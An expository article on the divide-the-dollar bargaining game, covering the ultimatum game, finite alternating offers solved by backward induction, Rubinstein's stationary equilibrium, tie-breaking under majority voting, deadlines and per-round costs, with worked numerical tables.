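# The divide-the-dollar game: Markov equilibria, tie-breaking and how the number of rounds changes the proposer's advantage

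## The game, its rules and the terms used to solve it

The divide-the-dollar game is a model of bargaining from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A group has a fixed sum to share, usually one dollar. One player, the proposer, suggests a split, and the others, the responders, accept or reject it. If enough accept, the split stands; otherwise, another round begins with a new proposal, perhaps from a different player. Each player cares only about her own share. The two-player game represents haggling over a price, while versions with more players usually represent a legislature dividing a budget. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) introduced the legislative case to the theory.

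Much of the literature is about the proposer's advantage, which is the first proposer's share in equilibrium minus an equal share of the dollar. An equilibrium is a set of plans such that no player gains by changing her own plan alone. A proposer who keeps 70 cents has an advantage of 20 cents in a game with two players and about 37 cents in a game with three.

Smith (1998), in *Rethinking Bargaining Theory*, attributes the proposer's advantage to what he calls a temporal monopoly, in which only the proposer can speak for a moment and the responder must take the offer or bear the loss from a delay. Smith doubts that real haggling works like this. If it did, he argues, people would compete for the right to make the offer. His objection is fair for a street market but weaker for a legislature, where written rules assign the right to propose.

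### Another game with the same name

Some papers use the name "divide the dollar" for a game with no proposer. *Implementing equal division with an ultimatum threat* (Cetemen and Karagözoğlu, 2013) describes its standard form, in which all players name their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to a dollar or less, each player gets what she demanded. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. John Nash studied this demand game in 1953. Its drawback is that any split that adds up to exactly a dollar is an equilibrium. If one player demands 80 cents, the other can do no better than demand 20, and vice versa.

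Cetemen and Karagözoğlu fix this by bringing back a proposer. When the demands exceed the dollar, the player with the smallest demand proposes how to cut the excess, and everyone gets nothing if the proposal is refused. Suppose two players demand 60 and 70 cents. The first becomes the proposer and cuts the whole 30-cent excess from the other's demand, leaving that player with 40 cents. Each player therefore wants to demand less than the other, and the undercutting stops only when both demand 50 cents.

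### The rules that vary

In the sequential game, models differ over who proposes after a rejection. Two players usually take turns, as in the two-round game in Osborne's lecture slides, *ECO2030* (2018). In larger groups, a random draw often picks the proposer in each round, as in Evdokimov's *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (2026). Games also differ in what players know about the draw. In the laboratory games in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025), subjects learned one round ahead who would propose next, learned only the name of one player who would not, or learned nothing. In other models, one player makes every proposal. The literature calls this player the agenda setter, a role meant to represent a committee chair or a party leader.

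The rules also set how many players must agree. With two players, the single responder must consent. With more, the rule may require everyone or only a majority. Under majority rule the proposer needs just a minimal winning coalition, the smallest group whose votes pass a proposal, and she can leave everyone else with nothing. How many other votes she needs depends on whether she has one herself. In the three-player games of Agranov and colleagues she does, so she needs one more. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), the permanent proposer has no vote but does take a share. With three voters, four people divide the dollar, so an equal share is 25 cents and she has to win two votes.

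Under a closed rule, the game ends when a proposal is accepted, and the dollar is divided as proposed. In the main model of Ali and colleagues, an accepted proposal instead becomes the new default, the division that applies if no further proposal passes, and the proposer can try to replace it in the next round. Only the default in place after the last round is paid out, so before accepting a proposal, a voter has to consider what the proposer will do once it becomes the default. Legislatures also use open rules, which let members amend a proposal before the final vote. Britz and Gersbach (2026) re-examined that case in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* and found longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted.

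The rules allow T rounds, where T may be finite or infinite. If T is finite, the rules must also state what everyone gets when the last proposal fails, which is nothing in the simplest version and some fixed payoff for each player in others. Ali and colleagues defend a finite T with the example of a budget for one fiscal year, which a legislature cannot go on negotiating into the next. Smith cites the economist Ariel Rubinstein's caution that a modeller should include a last period only if the players themselves have it in mind. The two positions are reasonably compatible when there is a hard deadline, but a finite T is harder to justify for ordinary haggling, where the players foresee no deadline.

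| Model | Who proposes | Whose consent | Effect of acceptance | Last round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osborne, two-round game | The two players in turn | The other player | Game ends | Yes |
| Evdokimov | A random draw each round | Every member of the coalition proposed | Game ends | No |
| Agranov and colleagues | A random draw, sometimes announced a round ahead | Two of three players | Game ends | Yes, after one to three rounds |
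| Ali and colleagues, main model | One permanent proposer | A majority of the voters | Sets the next default | Yes |

### One round

With two players and T = 1, this is the ultimatum game. The proposer names a split, the responder accepts or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Game theorists solve it by backward induction. They find the best choice at the last decision, then move back one decision and find the best choice there, taking the later choice as given.

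The responder decides last. He gets nothing if he rejects an offer, so he accepts any positive amount. The proposer can foresee this and has no reason to be generous. In the only solution, as Osborne sets it out, she offers nothing and keeps the whole dollar, and the responder accepts every offer. Her advantage is 50 cents, the most that a two-player game allows.

If the proposer offers nothing, the responder gets zero whether he accepts or rejects, so self-interest does not settle his answer. Suppose he rejected zero and accepted any positive amount. There would then be no best offer, because a smaller positive offer would always leave the proposer with more. An equilibrium requires a best offer, so in the only equilibrium the responder accepts zero. This argument assumes that the dollar can be divided without limit, and it no longer holds if the smallest unit is a cent.

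The method is the same under majority rule, but who gets paid changes. Agranov and colleagues describe a legislature of three, Alice, Bob and Carol, in which Carol proposes in the last round. Suppose that if her proposal fails, Alice gets 20 cents, Bob gets 30 and Carol gets 10. Carol needs one vote besides her own, and Alice's is cheaper than Bob's. So Carol offers Alice 20 cents, gives Bob nothing and keeps 80.

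Backward induction finds a subgame perfect equilibrium, and the ultimatum game shows why the ordinary notion of equilibrium is too weak here. Suppose the responder plans to reject any offer under 50 cents. If the proposer believes him, her best reply is to offer 50. Neither can then gain by changing plans alone, so their plans form an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. But if she offered 40 cents, he would not want to carry out his threat, because he would lose 40 cents by rejecting. A subgame perfect equilibrium requires the players' strategies to be best replies to each other from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. This rules out the responder's plan, because rejecting is not his best reply once he has been offered 40 cents.

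### What a rejection is worth

When the game has more than one round, players can still receive money after a rejection, so they have to consider what continuing is worth. The discount factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the present value of a dollar received one round later. With δ = 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents today, and 50 cents agreed in round three is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 50 = 40.5 cents in round one. Agranov and colleagues set δ to 1, so a dollar is worth the same in every round.

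A player's continuation value is what she expects to get if the present proposal fails, valued as of now. Suppose two players have two rounds, and a coin toss before each round picks the proposer. If they reach the second round, they play the ultimatum game, and whoever wins the toss takes the dollar. Before that toss each player expects 50 cents, which is worth 45 cents in round one if δ = 0.9. This is each player's continuation value. The first responder accepts anything above 45 cents and rejects anything below it, so the first proposer offers exactly 45 and keeps 55. Adding a second round cuts the proposer's advantage over an even split from 50 cents to 5, because the responder can now reject an offer and still expect a share of the dollar.

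Evdokimov treats a player's continuation value as the cost of bringing that player into a coalition. This cost can differ a lot from what the player's position suggests. One round before Carol's proposal, with no discounting, the continuation values are 20 cents for Alice, nothing for Bob and 80 cents for Carol. Bob would get 30 cents if bargaining finally failed, but this doesn't raise his continuation value because he expects Carol to leave him out before that happens.

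### Markov and stationary equilibrium

Subgame perfection still lets players react to anything that has happened, such as a low offer three rounds ago. In games with more than two players, such plans can support many different divisions, so theorists often look only at Markov equilibria. A Markov equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which play depends only on the current state: who is proposing, what the default is and how many rounds are left. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) gives a general way to find the state. Roughly, two histories belong to the same state if the players face the same choices after both and each player ranks their own plans the same way, provided that the other players also ignore the difference between the histories.

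In the coin-toss game, "accept 45 cents or more in round one and anything in round two" is a Markov strategy. Adding "unless the other player offered me less than 20 cents in round one" to the round-two rule would make it non-Markov, because the earlier offer does not affect what the players can still win.

The acceptable strategy here uses a cutoff of 45 cents when there is a round to come and zero in the last round. A Markov strategy in a finite game may depend on the number of rounds left, because that number affects what players can expect. A stationary equilibrium is a Markov equilibrium in which play does not depend on the round number either. Maskin and Tirole define stationary strategies for games that look the same from every period on, and such games cannot have a last round. If the coin-toss game has no last round, each player still expects 50 cents from the next round, which is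 worth 45 cents now. Offering 45 cents and accepting 45 or more is then a best plan in every round, so the equilibrium is stationary. When two players take turns, a stationary strategy may still depend on whose turn it is, but not on how many turns have passed.

One practical reason for the Markov restriction is that it leaves fewer equilibria to choose from. Maskin and Tirole add that it is the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality and that it treats bygones as bygones. They also quote an objection by Rubinstein, in which a player's stationary plan is to demand half, but she has demanded 60 percent for 17 rounds running. Under stationarity, the other player still expects her to demand half in round 18, having learned nothing from the earlier rounds. Maskin and Tirole answer that the players in this example are really unsure of each other's preferences, and that a version of the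 concept in which beliefs change covers such games. I don't think that answer fits here, because a player can know another's preferences and still be unsure of her plan, and 17 rounds of evidence ought to affect what he expects.

### Voting as if one's vote decided the outcome

Under majority voting, unlike in two-player bargaining, an equilibrium can include votes that go against every voter's interest when no single vote would change the outcome. Suppose there is one round, with a permanent proposer who has no vote and three voters, and everyone gets nothing if the proposal fails. The proposer offers each voter 25 cents, and all three vote no. If one voter switched to yes, the proposal would still fail by two votes to one, so no voter gains by switching alone. The three refusals are therefore best replies to each other and can be part of an equilibrium, even though every voter would be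 better off if the proposal passed. Similarly, with a default of 25 cents each, all three might vote to give the proposer the whole dollar, because one voter switching to no would not stop it.

Theorists rule out both cases by assuming that people vote as if they were pivotal, meaning as if their own vote decided the outcome. In the version that Ali and colleagues use, a voter votes yes if he strictly prefers the final result of passing the proposal to the final result of rejecting it, and no if he strictly prefers the reverse. When accepted proposals become defaults, the final result of passing a proposal may be very different from the proposal itself. Evdokimov states the same idea as a ban on weakly dominated votes, as do Agranov and colleagues. A vote is weakly dominated if switching it would never leave the player worse off and would sometimes leave him better off.

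The assumption is milder than it may sound. Ali and colleagues point out that when voters always have strict preferences, the assumption leads to the same outcomes as a roll call in a fixed order, which needs no special assumption about voting. If the first two voters in a roll call split, the third knows that his vote decides the outcome.

### Ties

As-if-pivotal voting does not restrict how a voter votes when he is indifferent between the two results. A model therefore also needs a tie-breaking rule, which specifies what a player does when two choices give the same payoff. In the coin-toss game, the responder is indifferent when offered exactly 45 cents, and under the usual rule he accepts.

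Assuming that indifferent voters accept the proposal is often harmless. Evdokimov adopts the rule without loss of generality, and Agranov and colleagues explain why it matters little in their closed-rule games: if an indifferent partner refused, the proposer could add a token amount and still keep almost everything. But Ali and colleagues note that the rule may bias the game in favour of a permanent proposer, so they also let voters break ties against her, as long as each voter breaks the same tie the same way every time.

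Tie-breaking is capricious when a voter breaks the same tie differently in different rounds. For example, a voter who gets nothing under either of two divisions might vote for the first over the second in round one, then for the second over the first in round two. Such ties come up constantly when a majority can leave the remaining voters with nothing. Ali and colleagues show that capricious voters can limit what even a permanent proposer gets.

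## Two players and a fixed number of rounds

In the ultimatum game, the proposer keeps the whole dollar because the responder never gets to make an offer. In the alternating-offers game, the players take turns proposing for up to T rounds, Ann in odd rounds and Bob in even ones. The game ends when a player accepts an offer. If they reject all T offers, both get nothing. Ann and Bob have the same discount factor, which is 0.9 in the examples unless the text gives another.

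Ingolf Ståhl solved finite games of this kind in his book *Bargaining Theory* (1972). *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) names him as the first to investigate alternating offers, and Smith credits him with the first rigorous unique prediction in a dynamic model with credible threats. Ståhl had business negotiations in mind. According to a 1974 notice in the Danish journal Nationaløkonomisk Tidsskrift, the book's examples include the price of a merger and the division of a market between two companies. His players chose from a finite list of possible agreements (van Damme, Selten and Winter, *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit*, 1989). Later textbooks let the players divide the dollar as finely as they like, which makes the solution simpler.

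### Working back from the last round

If T = 1, Ann makes the only offer and keeps everything.

If T = 2, Bob makes the last offer, so he takes the whole dollar if play gets that far. He therefore rejects anything under 90 cents in round one, so Ann offers exactly 90 and keeps 10.

If T = 3, Ann also makes the last offer. If Bob rejects her first offer, he becomes the first proposer in a two-round game and gets 10 cents. That is worth 9 cents to him in round one, so Ann offers him 9 cents and keeps 91.

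The same step works for any number of rounds. Let s(T) be the first proposer's share when the rules allow T rounds. A responder who rejects becomes the first proposer in a game with T − 1 rounds, so his continuation value is δ·s(T − 1). The proposer offers him that much, he accepts, and she keeps the rest:

s(T) = 1 − δ·s(T − 1), with s(1) = 1.

Ann has no reason to make an offer that Bob would reject. After a rejection, she would be the responder in the shorter game and would get 1 − s(T − 1) a round later, which is worth δ − δ·s(T − 1) now. Agreeing at once gives her 1 − δ more, the value the dollar loses in one round of delay. The players therefore agree in round one whatever T is, and the later rounds matter only because they determine the smallest share Bob will accept.

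Substituting the recursion into itself gives s(T) = 1 − δ + δ² − δ³ and so on, up to T terms. A one-page handout, University of Waterloo's *Finite Horizon Bilateral Bargaining (Stahl)*, derives this sum for an odd number of rounds. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application* prove the result for an even number. Because the sum is a geometric series, one formula covers both cases:

s(T) = (1 − (−δ)^T) / (1 + δ).

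At δ = 0.9 it gives these values, in dollars:

| Rounds allowed (T) | Who makes the last offer | First proposer's share | Proposer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 1.000 | +0.500 |
| 2 | Bob | 0.100 | −0.400 |
| 3 | Ann | 0.910 | +0.410 |
| 4 | Bob | 0.181 | −0.319 |
| 5 | Ann | 0.837 | +0.337 |
| 6 | Bob | 0.247 | −0.253 |
| 10 | Bob | 0.343 | −0.157 |
| 11 | Ann | 0.691 | +0.191 |
| 50 | Bob | 0.524 | +0.024 |
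| 51 | Ann | 0.529 | +0.029 |
| Limit as T grows | – | 0.526 | +0.026 |

### Moving first and moving last

Ann's share swings up and down because each extra round changes who makes the last offer. When T is odd, she makes both the first offer and the last. When T is even, Bob makes the last one. The formula splits into a part for each effect:

s(T) = 1/(1 + δ) + δ^T/(1 + δ) if T is odd,

s(T) = 1/(1 + δ) − δ^T/(1 + δ) if T is even.

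The term 1/(1 + δ) does not depend on T and equals 52.6 cents, so moving first is worth 2.6 cents more than an equal share. Battigalli (2023) notes in *Bargaining with Alternating Offers* that this gain comes from impatience. Bob loses something by waiting for his turn, and Ann can keep part of what he would lose.

The term δ^T/(1 + δ) is the gain from moving last. It is 47.4 cents when T = 1, 42.6 cents when T = 2, 16.5 cents when T = 11 and about a quarter of a cent when T = 50. Ann receives this amount when T is odd and loses it to Bob when T is even.

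The last offer is worth much more than the first because rejecting it leaves the players with nothing, while each earlier rejection can be thought of as shrinking what is left of the dollar by a tenth. Mao (2015), in *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model with Deterministic Procedures*, credits Avner Shaked and John Sutton with the observation that each player's share is the sum of the pieces that would disappear during that player's turns as proposer. In the three-round game, a rejection would destroy 10 cents in round one, another 9 in round two and the remaining 81 in round three. Ann proposes in rounds one and three, so she gets 10 + 81 = 91 cents and Bob gets 9.

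At δ = 0.9, this effect leaves Ann with less than half the dollar in every game with an even number of rounds and fewer than 30 rounds in total. This qualifies Smith's point that people would compete to make the offer if proposing were such an advantage, because in a two-round game they would compete to go second.

If the players do not mind waiting, δ = 1 and moving first gives no advantage. The last-mover gain never shrinks, so the recursion becomes s(T) = 1 − s(T − 1). Ann's share alternates 1, 0, 1, 0, … as T increases and never approaches a limit. Without discounting, whoever makes the last offer gets the entire dollar, however many rounds away that offer is. Ozdaglar (2005), in *Game Theory*, calls this result the "Last Mover's Advantage".

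The size of the gain also depends on what happens when the last offer fails. Battigalli solves a version in which the players then receive a default division one round later. If this default is an even split, the last responder can hold out for 45 cents, so the last proposer keeps 55 cents instead of the whole dollar. Backward induction then gives Ann 55 cents with one round, 50.5 with two and 54.6 with three. The last-mover gain is a twentieth of what it was, and Ann no longer falls below half. The large swings in the table therefore come mostly from the assumption that a missed deadline leaves the players with nothing, which fits some negotiations much better than others.

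### Two ways to have many rounds

In the table, δ stays at 0.9 while T grows, so each extra round moves the deadline further into the future and the last-mover gain shrinks toward zero. Going from 10 rounds to 11 raises Ann's share by 35 cents, but going from 50 to 51 raises it by half a cent. Her share approaches 1/(1 + δ), which is also the first proposer's share when there is no last round.

Many real deadlines set a date rather than a number of offers. *A characterization of a limit solution for finite horizon bargaining problems* (Imai and Salonen, 2012) gives the example of two firms negotiating a merger before a tax benefit expires. If the firms exchange offers more quickly, they fit in more rounds, but the benefit still expires on the same day.

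Let τ be the time until the deadline and Δ the length of a round, so that T = τ/Δ. If players discount the future at a constant rate r, the discount factor for a round is δ = e^(−rΔ), where e is the constant 2.718…. Shorter rounds bring δ closer to 1, because less time passes between offers. Over all T rounds, however, the discounting comes to δ^T = e^(−rΔT) = e^(−rτ), and this depends only on the deadline. In the formula for s(T), the numerator stays at 1 + e^(−rτ) for odd T or 1 − e^(−rτ) for even T, while the denominator rises towards 2. Ann's share therefore tends to

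(1 + e^(−rτ))/2 if she makes the last offer,

(1 − e^(−rτ))/2 if Bob does.

As the time before the deadline is divided into more rounds, the first-mover gain disappears but the last-mover gain remains. Suppose a dollar at the deadline is worth 90 cents today, so e^(−rτ) = 0.9. Ann gets 5.03 cents with 10 rounds and 95.5 cents with 11. With 50 rounds she gets 5.01 cents, and with 51 she gets 95.1 cents. Faster bargaining therefore does not close the gap between games with odd and even numbers of rounds.

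At ordinary interest rates, the last proposer gets nearly the whole dollar unless the deadline is years away. If r is 10 percent a year, she gets 99.9 cents when the deadline is a week away, 95 cents when it is a year away, and 52.5 cents when it is 30 years away. Van Damme and colleagues mention a related case in which the number of rounds stays fixed while each round becomes very short. The whole negotiation then takes almost no time, so the last proposer gets almost everything.

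This is hard to accept as a description of real deadlines. Two firms with a week to negotiate do not know whether they will have time for 50 offers or 51, yet in the model that difference determines who gets nearly the whole dollar. The last mover's large gain requires both players to know from the start who will make the last offer. If a coin toss before each round chooses the proposer instead, the first proposer keeps the same 55 cents as in the two-round coin-toss game for every T from two upwards. As the rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1 and the proposer's advantage falls to zero.

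Even when a coin toss decides who proposes, a fixed deadline can affect the result. Imai and Salonen let the players have unequal fallbacks if they miss the deadline. Suppose Ann would have 20 cents without a deal and Bob nothing. If they reached the last round, Ann would expect 60 cents before the toss, because she would take the whole dollar if she won and Bob would have to offer her 20 cents if he won. In the limit of very short rounds, her expected share today is a weighted average of those 60 cents and an even split, with weight e^(−rτ) on the 60 cents. When e^(−rτ) = 0.9, her expected share is 59 cents. Her better fallback matters less when the deadline is further away.

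### When one player is more patient

Ozdaglar solves the alternating game with different discount factors, δA for Ann and δB for Bob. With two rounds, Ann gets 1 − δB. Her patience does not matter, because Bob would leave her nothing in round two. With three rounds, she gets 1 − δB + δA·δB, which rises with her patience because Bob would have to offer her enough in round two to keep her from waiting for round three.

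If one player has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.8, Ann gets 20 cents in the two-round game and 92 in the three-round game when she is the more patient player. When Bob is, she gets 10 and 82. Who makes the last offer matters much more than patience in these short games, but patience matters more in a long enough game. As rounds are added at the same discount factors, Ann's share tends to (1 − δB)/(1 − δA·δB), which is 71 cents if she is the more patient player and 36 if Bob is.

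### Any fixed order of proposers

Mao considers every order of proposers that both players know in advance, not just strict turns. For example, Ann might make two offers, then Bob three, then Ann one more. He proves that each order leads to a single equilibrium division and that the players agree on it in round one.

The calculation is similar to the one for alternating offers, except that only a change of proposer matters. Suppose Ann makes the first m offers, Bob the next n and Ann the k after that. During Ann's opening run Bob can do nothing but wait for his own turn, which is m rounds away. Ann therefore offers him what he will get when his turn comes, discounted m times. Bob's first offer to Ann likewise discounts her later share n times. Ann's share is

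1 − δB^m + δB^m·δA^n − δB^(m+k)·δA^n + …,

with one more term for each further change of proposer. If she makes two offers, Bob three and Ann the last, her share at a common δ of 0.9 is 1 − 0.9² + 0.9⁵, or 78 cents. The length of the final run has no effect, because a player who will make all the remaining offers can demand everything at once. In the extreme case where Ann makes every offer, she gets the whole dollar for any T. Binmore and colleagues leave such one-sided procedures out of their survey because they give all the bargaining power to the proposer.

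An extra offer helps the player who makes it. If Ann makes three offers at the start instead of two, her share rises from 78 cents to 80. If Bob makes four offers in the middle instead of three, Ann's share falls to 72 cents.

Mao also asks which divisions someone could bring about just by choosing the order of proposers. If δA + δB is at least 1, any division is possible, though matching it exactly may require an infinite sequence of offers. With both discount factors at 0.9, Ann gets 50.3 cents if she makes the first six offers, Bob makes the next 26 and she makes the last one. Further changes of proposer could bring her share as close to 50 cents as desired.

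If δA + δB is less than 1, almost no division is possible. Suppose both discount factors are 0.4. If Ann goes first, Bob has to wait at least one round, so he can never get more than 40 cents and she always gets at least 60. If Bob goes first, she gets at most 40. No order gives her between 40 and 60 cents, so an equal split is impossible. The remaining ranges have similar gaps, as do the smaller ranges within them, and so on until the possible divisions have a total length of zero. This happens because impatient players care little about distant rounds, so rearranging those rounds hardly changes what they accept now.

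Mao concludes that a slight fall in the discount factors could take a designer from full control over the result to almost none, but this is true only if the designer insists on an exact division. With both discount factors at 0.49, the widest gap between achievable divisions runs from 49 to 51 cents, so some order of proposers still comes within about a cent of any target.

### A responder who loses count

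Backward induction requires the players to know how many rounds are left. Wittbrodt (2026), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, drops this assumption for the responder. One player makes all the offers, up to a known maximum of T, and the other cannot tell which round he is in or remember earlier offers. Because Wittbrodt does not mean literal forgetting, the responder could be a negotiating committee whose standing mandate makes it apply the same acceptance rule on the first day and the last.

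In the main model the proposer can choose between only two agreements, for example 75 cents for her and 25 for the responder, or 50 cents each. A responder who kept count of the rounds would accept 25 cents in the last round, and therefore in every round, so the proposer would offer 25 cents in the first round and he would accept. A responder who has lost count may refuse 25 cents even in the last round, because he can't tell a final offer from an early one.

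If the players are patient enough, there are three kinds of equilibrium, two of which end in immediate agreement. In one of these two, the proposer always offers 25 cents and the responder accepts. In the other, she always offers 50 cents, because he would probably turn down 25 in the hope of getting 50 next time.

The remaining equilibrium involves delay. The proposer offers 25 cents in every round before the last, and in the last round she sometimes offers 50 instead. She is willing to make either offer in that round only if both give her the same expected payoff. Offering 50 cents leaves her with a certain 50, while offering 25 leaves her with 75 if the responder accepts, so he must accept 25 cents with probability two-thirds. Since he cannot tell the rounds apart, he accepts it with the same probability in every round. The first offer therefore fails one time in three, however distant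 the deadline is. The players may miss the deadline and get nothing, and this becomes more likely as they become more patient.

The delay mostly disappears when the players can divide the dollar freely. If the responder expected to get x next round, the proposer could offer him slightly more than δx now, and he would accept. When δ is below 1, she can undercut any positive future offer this way, so she offers nothing and he accepts immediately, as in the ultimatum game. Wittbrodt finds delay only at δ = 1, and only if the proposer's later offers depend on her earlier ones, which a Markov equilibrium does not allow.

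## Two players and no last round

Rubinstein (1982) removed the final offer from the alternating-offers game in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Ann still proposes in odd rounds and Bob in even ones. Acceptance still ends the game, but rejection always leads to another round. If they never agree, both get nothing.

Such a game has no last round from which to start backward induction. Ståhl had also studied bargaining without a fixed end, but Binmore and colleagues explain that his players' preferences change over time, so that at some critical round one of them would rather yield than continue, whatever might happen next. Ståhl could then work backward from that round as if it were the last. Rubinstein's players have no such round, because they face the same game every time the same person proposes.

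Nash equilibrium also allows any split, as Ray (2006) shows in *Binding Agreements I*. Suppose Ann and Bob always propose 80 cents for Ann and 20 for Bob, and each refuses anything less than their own part. Neither can gain by changing plans alone. But if δ = 0.9, the 20 cents that Bob expects next round are worth 18 cents now, so he should accept an offer of 19, yet under his plan he would refuse it. Subgame perfection therefore rules these plans out.

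### The stationary equilibrium

Suppose that play does not depend on the round number, and let v be what a player gets whenever it is her turn to propose. A responder who rejects becomes the proposer one round later, so his continuation value is δv. The proposer offers him exactly that and keeps the rest:

v = 1 − δv, which gives v = 1/(1 + δ).

An endless game has as many rounds left after a rejection as before it, so this equation is the recursion for a fixed number of rounds with the same value on both sides. At δ = 0.9, the proposer keeps 52.6 cents and the responder gets 47.4.

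If the players have different discount factors, there are two equations, vA = 1 − δB·vB for Ann and vB = 1 − δA·vA for Bob. Substituting the second into the first gives Ann's share when she proposes first:

vA = (1 − δB)/(1 − δA·δB).

In *Equilibrium analysis of N-seller and N-buyer Bargaining Games*, Li (2015) states that this formula requires at least one discount factor below 1 and at least one above 0. If only Ann is perfectly patient, she gets the whole dollar, because delay makes it worth less to Bob but not to her.

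The plans form an equilibrium because neither player can gain by departing from them once, as the case of δ = 0.9 shows. If Ann offers Bob more than 47.4 cents, he accepts and she keeps less than the 52.6 cents her plan gives her. If she offers less, he rejects and offers her 47.4 cents next round, which is worth only 42.6 now. As a responder, she can refuse 47.4 cents and keep 52.6 a round later, but that is worth 47.4 now, so she gains nothing. The same reasoning applies to Bob.

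A long series of departures does not help Ann either. If some endless series gained her a cent, the departures in the first 100 rounds would have to produce nearly all of it, because whatever happens after round 100 is worth less than a hundredth of a cent to her today. But the last of these departures gains her nothing on its own, so she loses nothing by dropping it. She can then drop the one before it for the same reason, and so on back to the first, so together they gain her nothing.

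### Why two players have no other equilibrium

Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Rasmusen (2001) calls the original proof difficult and points to an easier one by Shaked and Sutton, in a 1984 paper on involuntary unemployment. They put limits on what a proposer can get in any equilibrium, without first working out what the equilibria look like.

Let M be the most that the first proposer gets in any subgame perfect equilibrium, and m the least. With a common discount factor, M and m are the same whether Ann or Bob goes first.

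If Bob rejects Ann's first offer, he becomes the first proposer in an identical game, where he can get at most M. This is worth δM now, so he accepts anything above δM. Ann can therefore secure 1 − δM, or as close to it as she likes:

m ≥ 1 − δM.

Bob also knows that he will get at least m if he rejects, so he refuses anything below δm. If he accepts Ann's offer, she keeps at most 1 − δm. If he rejects it, he will keep at least m next round and leave her at most 1 − m, which is worth δ − δm now and is even less. Either way,

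M ≤ 1 − δm.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives m ≥ 1 − δ + δ²m, so m is at least 1/(1 + δ). Substituting the first into the second gives M ≤ 1 − δ + δ²M, so M is at most 1/(1 + δ). Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 1/(1 + δ).

Nobody can get more than a dollar, so at δ = 0.9, m is at least 10 cents. M is therefore at most 91 cents, which makes m at least 18.1 cents and M at most 83.7 cents. These five limits, starting with the dollar, are the first proposer's shares in games with one, two, three, four and five rounds. Games with an odd number of rounds give upper limits on the first proposer's share in the endless game, and games with an even number give lower limits. Binmore and colleagues describe a geometric version of this method that works even if the players' preferences change over time, as long as delay always shrinks what is available.

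The proof allows the players' strategies to depend on the past. Ann may plan to punish a low offer for twenty rounds, and Bob may plan to reward a generous one, but no equilibrium with such plans gives either player a different amount. For two impatient players, considering only Markov equilibria therefore excludes no equilibrium payoffs, at least when they can divide the dollar finely. If there is a smallest coin, other equilibria can exist.

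### How large the proposer's advantage is

Subtracting half a dollar from 1/(1 + δ) leaves a proposer's advantage of (1 − δ)/(2(1 + δ)).

| Discount factor (δ) | First proposer's share | Responder's share | Proposer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 cents | 33.3 cents | 16.7 cents |
| 0.9 | 52.6 cents | 47.4 cents | 2.6 cents |
| 0.99 | 50.3 cents | 49.7 cents | 0.3 cents |

The proposer's advantage vanishes as δ approaches 1. Shorter rounds bring δ closer to 1, so two equally patient players who can answer each other quickly split the dollar almost evenly. When the number of rounds is fixed, by contrast, quicker offers leave nearly everything to whoever would make the last offer.

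Differences in patience still matter when rounds are short. If Ann discounts the future at rate rA and Bob at rate rB, her share tends to rB/(rA + rB) as the rounds get shorter. If Ann's rate is 5 percent a year and Bob's is 10 percent, her share tends to two-thirds of the dollar, whoever starts.

Li values the first move by letting the players bid for it. The winner pays the bid to the other player out of the dollar, and they then bargain over what remains. With a common discount factor of 0.9, the winning bid is 5 cents and each player ends up with half the dollar. Smith's prediction that people would compete for the right to make the offer holds here, although that right is worth rather little.

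### When waiting costs nothing

At δ = 1 the result no longer holds. In the earlier plans, Ann and Bob always propose 80 cents for her and 20 for him, and each refuses anything less. At δ = 0.9 Bob could not stick to his refusal, because his 20 cents would lose value while he waited. Without discounting, waiting doesn't reduce their value, so he has no reason to accept 19. Neither player can do better against the other's plan, and the plans do not depend on the round number, so they form a stationary equilibrium.

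The same is true of any other split, including one that gives either player everything. When both discount factors are 1, the equations for Ann and Bob both reduce to vA = 1 − vB, which is not enough to determine the two shares. The answer v = 1/2 follows only if we assume that both players get the same amount when they propose.

The theory thus predicts a nearly even split when δ is slightly below 1, but no particular split when δ = 1. If instead the number of rounds is fixed and there is no discounting, the last proposer gets the whole dollar. An even split is a reasonable prediction for players who care very little about delay, provided they care at least a little.

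### A fixed cost for every round

Rubinstein also solved the game for players who pay a fixed amount, such as a lawyer's daily fee, for each round that passes without agreement. The result is far more lopsided. If Ann's cost per round is lower than Bob's and she proposes first, she gets the whole dollar. If her cost is higher, she gets only an amount equal to his cost per round.

Suppose that each round costs Ann 1 cent and Bob 2, and that Ann would keep 60 cents as proposer. When Bob proposes, he has to offer her only 59, because refusing would cost her a cent, and he keeps 41. In the round before, he would therefore accept 39 cents from Ann, since refusing would cost him 2, and she can keep 61. Repeating the argument raises her share to 62 cents and so on, until nothing is left for Bob. In general, as Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) explains in *The Bargaining Trap*, each proposer extracts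 the other's cost of rejecting, so the player with the lower cost gains the difference every two rounds, and the number of rounds is unlimited.

With discounting, the pressure to settle weakens as a player's expected share shrinks, because she loses only a fraction of that share by waiting another round. If she expects nothing, she loses nothing by waiting. With a fixed cost, she pays the same amount for another round however little she expects from it.

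In Schweighofer-Kodritsch's version, a buyer and a seller may agree on a price above what the good is worth to the buyer. If the buyer's cost is slightly higher than the seller's, the buyer pays the highest price allowed, because only an agreement stops the costs. This doesn't happen if a responder can walk away, though the seller still takes all the gains from trade when proposing first.

In *Problem Set 9 (Extensive Games III)*, Rubinstein (2004) asks students to show that if both players have the same cost c, any split giving the first proposer at least c is possible in equilibrium. Stationary strategies are enough to produce these splits. For example, Ann could always propose 60 cents for herself and Bob could always offer her 60 − c, and 30 or 90 could replace 60 in both proposals. All these equilibria end in immediate agreement.

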